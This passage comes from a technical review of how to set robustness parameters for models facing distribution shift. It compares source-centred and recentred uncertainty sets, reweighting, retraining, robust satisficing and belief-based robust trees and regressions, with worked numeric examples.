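At that size the set also contains a distribution with 90% of people at 0 and another with 90% at 2. The model is trained to handle both, although only 5% of the deployment population is at 0 and only 5% is at 2. Even a small calibration sample would rule such distributions out. The problem is much less serious after a mild shift. If the deployment probabilities were 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, a c of 1.06 would be enough, and no distribution in the set would have more than half its people at one value.

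A simple decision shows the harm this can do. Suppose everyone must get the same treatment, and the benefit of A over B is −3 for people at 0 and +1 for people at 1 or 2. The average benefit of A is then 1 − 4q, where q is the share of people at 0. This is −0.33 at the source and +0.8 in deployment, so A is the right choice for deployment. But robust training around the source chooses B at every value of c, because A has the better worst case only if the largest and smallest q in the set add up to less than 1/2, and in a set centred on the source they add up to at least 2/3. All the candidates would be the same wrong rule, so no calibration set could help to choose among them.

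Li, Li and Luedtke suggest centring the set on the calibration sample instead. If the sample matched the deployment distribution exactly, a set around it with c = 1.06 would allow at most 13% of people at 0, and robust training would choose A. In the training objective, the analyst only needs to average over the calibration sample's inputs instead of the source inputs, and still estimates the treatment effect Ĉ from the source data. If the sample includes treatments and outcomes, the analyst can pool all the data to estimate Ĉ.

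At c = 1, this amounts to finding the rule with the highest plug-in score on the calibration inputs. Mo and colleagues' inputs-only method maximises the same score, but only over the candidates on the grid. Recentring can therefore find good rules that the grid lacks, but it can also overfit more easily to a sample of 50 people. It depends just as heavily on Ĉ, which was badly biased in Li, Li and Luedtke's simulation. An analyst could add the recentred rule to the candidates, but should then score it on new people with recorded outcomes, because it has the highest plug-in score by construction on the inputs used to train it.

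How to choose c for a recentred set is an open question. Li, Li and Luedtke suggest making the set a confidence set for the deployment distribution. For an input with three possible values, the usual large-sample approximation for a 95% set is c = √(1 + 5.99/m), where m is the number of calibration cases. This gives 1.14 for 20 cases, 1.015 for 200 and 1.0015 for 2,000. The approximation is poor when some values are rare. In the example, 36% of samples of 20 would contain nobody at 0, and then no value of c could make the set include a distribution with people at 0. The problem is worse with continuous inputs, because the set contains only reweightings of the sample and so never contains the deployment distribution. A Wasserstein set avoids this because it includes distributions that give probability to inputs missing from the sample.

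In their rejoinder, Mo and colleagues defend worst-case training as protection against shifts that nobody has specified, but they do not respond directly to the recentring proposal. Their main simulation gives a partial answer. Rules trained with sets much too small to contain the deployment distribution still did well there, so the set does not always have to cover the shift. Centring on the source also lets an analyst train candidates before any deployment data arrive, and use deployment outcomes to score them even when the treatment effects have changed. But if the only deployment data are inputs, and Ĉ is reliable, the case for centring on the source is weak.

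### One model for several deployments

Li, Li and Luedtke do find it natural to centre the set on the source when one model will serve several populations and the analyst judges each c by its lowest value across them. They expect such a rule to do well in those populations and in a variety of others where someone may use it later.

The lowest value can be a misleading target if some populations are sicker than others. Suppose three candidates have these values at two hospitals (the numbers are invented, and higher is better).

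| c | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Lowest value | Largest loss compared with the best c for a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Maximising the lowest value across hospitals gives c = 10, but moving there from c = 3 lowers the value for Hospital 1 by two points and raises it for Hospital 2 by only 0.2. Patients at Hospital 2 do worse under every rule, so the choice depends only on that hospital. Minimising the largest loss instead gives c = 3. Calibration samples of similar size also help, because a hospital with a very small sample can have the lowest estimated value by chance.

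A single model makes sense when a regulator must approve it, or when the hospitals that will use it are not all known yet.

### Tuning, reweighting and retraining

Instead of choosing among robust models, an analyst can estimate the density ratio from the deployment inputs and train on source data weighted by that ratio. This needs no deployment labels, but it assumes covariate shift and a source that includes every kind of person in the deployment population. Retraining part of the model on labelled deployment cases needs neither assumption, but it does assume that only the retrained part has to change and that there are enough labels to fit it.

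The next table shows how sampling error falls under each approach as the sample grows. The rows use different units, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Use of the sample | 20 cases | 200 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two classifiers that disagree on 15% of cases: upper limit on expected regret | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Reweighting with ten inputs: typical error in the estimated shift | 0.71 standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.12 |
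| Retraining a linear model with 12 slopes and an intercept: added squared error, relative to the outcome noise | 215% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Retraining only the intercept: added squared error, relative to the outcome noise | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The reweighting row assumes 1,000 source cases and independent normal inputs whose means shift while nothing else changes. With 20 deployment cases, the analyst would in effect train for a population centred about 0.7 standard deviations from the real one. That may still be better than training for the source if the true shift is two standard deviations, but not if it is only 0.3. The rejoinder's case for tuning a single number is that it avoids estimating the shift.

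After a large shift, few source cases resemble the deployment population, and collecting more deployment inputs does not solve this other problem with reweighting. For the same kind of normal shift, n source cases carry about as much information as n/exp(|μ|²) equally weighted ones, where |μ| is the distance between the means. When both of the inputs that matter move by 1.469 standard deviations, 1,000 source cases carry about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones. When both move by 1.958, the formula gives less than one, so in practice a single source case can dominate the training. In Mo and colleagues' simulation, tuning on 50 calibration cases still kept the relative regret to about 10% after that larger shift.

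Reweighting can be much easier when the inputs are simpler. In the three-point example, the analyst needs only the share of people at 0 to choose between A and B. With a sample of 20, the analyst would choose the wrong treatment less than 1% of the time by reweighting, but every time by tuning source-centred rules.

Even accurate weights do not always give the best model. Li, Li and Luedtke tested a method by Kallus, called retargeting, which gives more weight to people from whom a rule is easier to learn. The deployment and source populations were the same, so equal weights were correct. They trained single-threshold rules on 2,000 cases and repeated this 5,000 times. In one setting, people with very high or low inputs nearly all received the same treatment, and retargeting shifted the weight towards people for whom both treatments were common. Average regret was 0.006 with retargeting and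 0.053 with equal weights. In another setting, outcomes were least noisy for people whose treatment made no difference. Retargeting concentrated the weight on these people, who provide no information about the best rule, and average regret was 0.052 with retargeting and 0.004 with equal weights.

As a compromise, the analyst can flatten the weights by raising them to a power t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 every source case counts equally, and at t = 1 the weights are the full density ratios. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, t = 0.5 trains for a population halfway between the source and the deployment distribution. With the shift of 1.469 in two inputs, the 1,000 source cases are then worth about 340 equally weighted ones, compared with 13 at t = 1. The power t can be tuned like a robustness parameter, so models trained with flattened weights can go on the same grid as the robust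 ones. It is best to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often plentiful, and keep the labelled cases for scoring.

Retraining is the only one of the three approaches that can learn a new relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose that outcomes in a new hospital are two units lower for every patient than a model predicts, apart from noise with a variance of 1. The model's squared error rises by 4. Retraining the intercept on 20 cases removes this increase and adds only about 0.05 through estimation error, and tuning a robustness parameter is unlikely to do as well. Retraining all 13 coefficients on the same 20 cases would add about 2.15, which is still better than 4 but much worse than retraining the intercept alone. The new intercept would not help a treatment rule, because an equal fall in outcomes under both treatments does not change which treatment is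 better.

The analyst often doesn't know which part of the model has to change. If the slope for age is different at the new hospital, a new intercept will correct the average prediction but leave errors for both young and old patients. Retraining every slope would correct those errors too, given enough labels.

With about 20 labels, tuning or a very small adjustment is usually safer. With 2,000, retraining will often be better, because tuning can't beat the best candidate on the grid. With 200, it makes sense to try both. The analyst can retrain a few parameters on part of the sample and compare the result with the robust candidates on the rest, or use cross-validation so that every case contributes to both steps.

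### Reweighting source scores

With deployment inputs but no deployment labels, the analyst can still correct source-only selection for covariate shift. *Importance-weighted cross-validation* holds out source data as usual, but multiplies each held-out loss by the estimated density ratio before averaging. If the ratios are right, the weighted average estimates the deployment loss.

Suppose that two classifiers have the following error rates in the three-point example.

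| Input | Density ratio | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 10% | 30% |
| Ordinary source average | – | 20% | 27% |
| Weighted average | – | 37% | 21% |

Ordinary cross-validation would choose model 1, while the weighted version chooses model 2, which makes far fewer errors in deployment.

An analyst who trusts the ratios could also train with them. Using them to score finished models is less demanding, because the weighted losses only have to rank a few models roughly correctly. Both uses are limited by the shortage of relevant source cases. Capping the largest weights reduces the noise but moves the score back towards the source average, which favours less robust models.

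Weighting source examples by their inputs fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label reverses in deployment, and weighting the source images cannot detect this. The method also cannot estimate how well a model performs on people over 80 if the source data includes none.

### Setting the parameter from a belief about the shift

Some analysts have no deployment data but have an idea of what will change. A shop may expect demand to rise, or an engineer may know how far a sensor tends to drift. Li and colleagues studied how to turn such beliefs into a robustness parameter before training. They considered cases where the analyst knows only the size of the shift or only its direction.

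Knowing the size of the shift favours DRO, because the Wasserstein radius is a limit on that size. Knowing the direction can favour robust satisficing, which limits how fast losses grow as the shift grows, rather than capping the shift. Li and colleagues found that the bound for robust satisficing can be tighter than DRO's when the analyst underestimates the shift by enough. Simulations with a two-product newsvendor supported both conclusions.

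In their toy problem, the loss is |1 − xz| and z = 1 at the source. An analyst who expects z to move by 0.5 could use DRO with a radius of 0.5, which picks x = 1. An analyst who also expects z to rise could use robust satisficing with a tolerance of one third, which picks x = 2/3, the ideal decision for z = 1.5.

| z in deployment | Loss with DRO (x = 1) | Loss with robust satisficing (x = 2/3) |
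|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

If z could move by 0.5 in either direction, DRO has the smaller worst-case loss. If z rises by much more than the analyst expected, robust satisficing loses half as much as DRO. Robust satisficing also has the smaller bound at z = 3, 1.67 compared with 2 for DRO.

In the problem with ten shops, where the analyst knows that demand will rise but may misjudge by how much, the result also depended on costs. Robust models order more stock in advance so that the shops need fewer emergency orders and transfers later. When stock ordered in advance was cheap, robust satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO if the analyst greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage narrowed as that stock became more expensive, and DRO eventually had the lower total cost when the analyst overestimated the rise.

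A radius equal to the expected size of the shift is only a starting point, because the best radius also depends on the shift's direction. An analyst who later collects some labelled cases can use them to compare that radius with smaller and larger ones.

### Rules based on how reliable each input is

Beliefs about individual inputs are sometimes easier to form than a belief about the whole distribution. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) considers survey data, where answers may change because someone rewords a question or a different person conducts the interview. For each input, the analyst states a probability ρ that the recorded value will stay the same. The method assumes that larger changes become less likely at a constant rate, so a change of j units in either direction has probability ρ(1 − ρ)^j.

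A hypothesis test then decides which changed versions of the training data belong in the uncertainty set. The method divides the probability of a set of changes by the probability of no change, and includes those changes if the ratio is at least λⁿ, where n is the number of training cases and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns the test into a budget:

total cost of all changes ≤ −n log λ,

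where changing an input by one unit costs log(1/(1 − ρ)). For an input with ρ = 0.8 the cost is 1.61, and for a less reliable one with ρ = 0.6 it is 0.92. With 100 training cases and λ = 0.85, the budget is 16.3. This pays for ten one-unit changes to the first input, or 17 to the second. The tree must classify as many cases as possible correctly after the most damaging changes that the budget allows.

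Even with the test, the analyst still has to choose a robustness parameter, λ, which does not work like an ordinary significance level. With four inputs at ρ = 0.8, the assumed distribution produces an average of 100 units of change across 100 cases, ten times the budget at λ = 0.85, so a typical shift lies far outside the set. The set can still be useful, since ten changes chosen to do the most damage can matter more than 100 random ones, but the stated probabilities do not determine the right λ. Justin and colleagues suggest choosing λ by a method such as cross-validation. Cross-validation on unaltered source data would again favour little robustness, so an analyst should first alter the held-out data in the ways that seem likely.

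Justin and colleagues tested seven values of λ on 12 public datasets, with 5,000 randomly altered test sets for each combination of settings. They compared the robust trees with ordinary trees tuned to avoid overfitting. Values of λ between 0.75 and 0.9 worked best. Robust trees raised accuracy by up to 12.48 points on the worst altered test set and by up to 4.85 points on average. In the same range of λ, they lost 5 to 10 points on average when the test data were not altered. Judged by average accuracy alone, robustness therefore seems worthwhile only if a shift is more likely than not, even with the largest average gain. An analyst who worries mainly about the worst case would accept it at a lower probability. At λ = 0.5, half or more of the trees had no splits and gave every case the same prediction.

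The gains hardly changed when Justin and colleagues set the true probability ρ up to 0.2 below the stated value, set it 0.1 above, or varied it at random for each input. All these test shifts still consisted of independent random changes, as the method assumes. A reworded question that pushes everyone's answer the same way would be a harder test.

*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to logistic regression and to continuous inputs. For a continuous input, the analyst states a range u and the probability ρ that the value will move by no more than u. The transport cost of moving the input by one unit is −log(1 − ρ)/u. For a categorical input with v possible values, the cost of a change is log(ρ(v − 1)/(1 − ρ)). The radius of the Wasserstein set is −log θ, where θ has the same role as λ.

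For example, suppose there is a 0.8 probability that a blood-pressure reading moves by at most 5 units, and the same probability that a yes-or-no answer doesn't change. The penalty is then 0.32 for each unit the reading moves and 1.39 for each changed answer. At θ = 0.85, the average penalty per case can be at most 0.16, which allows blood pressure to move by half a unit on average or 12% of the answers to change.

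This paper comes closest to directly comparing a belief about the shift with source-only selection. One of its benchmarks was a robust logistic regression that treats all inputs as equally likely to change, with a radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the source data. On 13 datasets with simulated shifts, the belief-based models did better over a wide range of θ, although, as with the trees, performance suffered when the uncertainty set was very small or very large. They reduced the average error in predicted probabilities by up to 36.19%, and the error on the worst test set by up to 41.70%. But the belief-based models also weighted the inputs differently from the benchmark, and their weights matched the way Sun and colleagues generated the main test shifts. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of a better radius from the benefit of knowing which inputs would change.

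### Estimating the next shift from past ones

An analyst with data from several past years or sites can measure how much the distribution changed before and assume that the next change will be similar. Suppose the mean of the inputs moved by 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations in five successive years. For normal inputs and k = 2, the formula c = exp(s²/2), where s is the change in standard deviations, gives 1.13 for the median change of 0.5 and 1.50 for the largest.

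Using the largest past change does not guarantee protection, because the next change may be larger. With five past changes, the chance of this is one in six if all six changes are equally likely to be the largest. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 past changes. The interval over which changes are measured should also match how long the model will be in use. A hospital that retrains its model every three years should measure changes over three years, which may be much larger than changes over one. If the yearly samples are small, the estimated changes will be too high, because the means of two samples differ by chance even when the population has not changed.

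The analyst can also use past data to choose a candidate, by training the candidates on earlier years and scoring them on later ones, for which labels already exist. This tests performance directly, which is useful because a set large enough to contain past shifts is not necessarily the best one for training. But it works only if future shifts resemble past ones. Zaveri's 2026 study found no clear benefit from a similar approach that scored models on left-out source domains. Neither approach can prepare a model for something new, such as a change in treatment guidelines or the first winter of a sensor with only summer records.

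### Why rules based on source data alone solve a different problem

Many published methods for setting the size of an uncertainty set use only the source sample. They protect against the chance that this sample does not represent the source population. For example, Gotoh, Kim and Lim's resampling shows how much a model's reward might have differed with another sample from the same population.

That error shrinks as the analyst collects more source data, but a shift does not. Suppose source patients average 50 years old, with a standard deviation of 10, and deployment patients average 55. Resampled averages will typically differ from the original by about 0.5 years with 400 source patients and 0.05 years with 40,000. The deployment population is five years older in both cases, and resampling will not produce an average close to 55.

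Theoretical rules for the Wasserstein radius have the same property. Li and colleagues note that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink towards zero as the source sample grows, so DRO protects against overfitting rather than against a substantial shift. One well-known rule shrinks the radius in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the size of the source sample and d is the dimension of the data, for d greater than 2. With ten dimensions, a thousand times as much data halves the radius. For linear models and some other structured problems, the radius can shrink as fast as 1/√n, so the same increase in data divides it by about 32. In both cases, an analyst with a very large source sample ends up close to ERM, however different the deployment population is.

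These rules are still useful when the source sample is small and the analyst expects no shift. If a shift is possible, a source-based value is one sensible candidate for the grid, but the grid should also include more robust ones. The table below matches the methods to the information an analyst has.

| What the analyst has | Method that suits | What it cannot protect against |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 to 200 labelled deployment cases | Tune the robustness parameter, perhaps with a small retrained adjustment among the candidates | A shift that every candidate handles badly |
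| Thousands of labelled deployment cases | Retrain on some and choose on the rest | Further changes after collection |
| Labelled samples from several deployments | Tune for the smallest worst loss across them | A population unlike any of them |
| Deployment inputs without labels | Importance-weighted scores, or a set centred on the inputs | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |
| A belief about the size of the shift | DRO with a matching radius | A much larger shift |
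| A belief about its direction | Robust satisficing | A shift the other way |
| Estimates of how reliable each input is | Hypothesis-test rules | Changes of a kind the rule does not assume |
| Records of past shifts | A radius based on the largest, or scores on later years | A shift without precedent |
| One source sample and nothing else | Resampling or cross-validation | Any shift |
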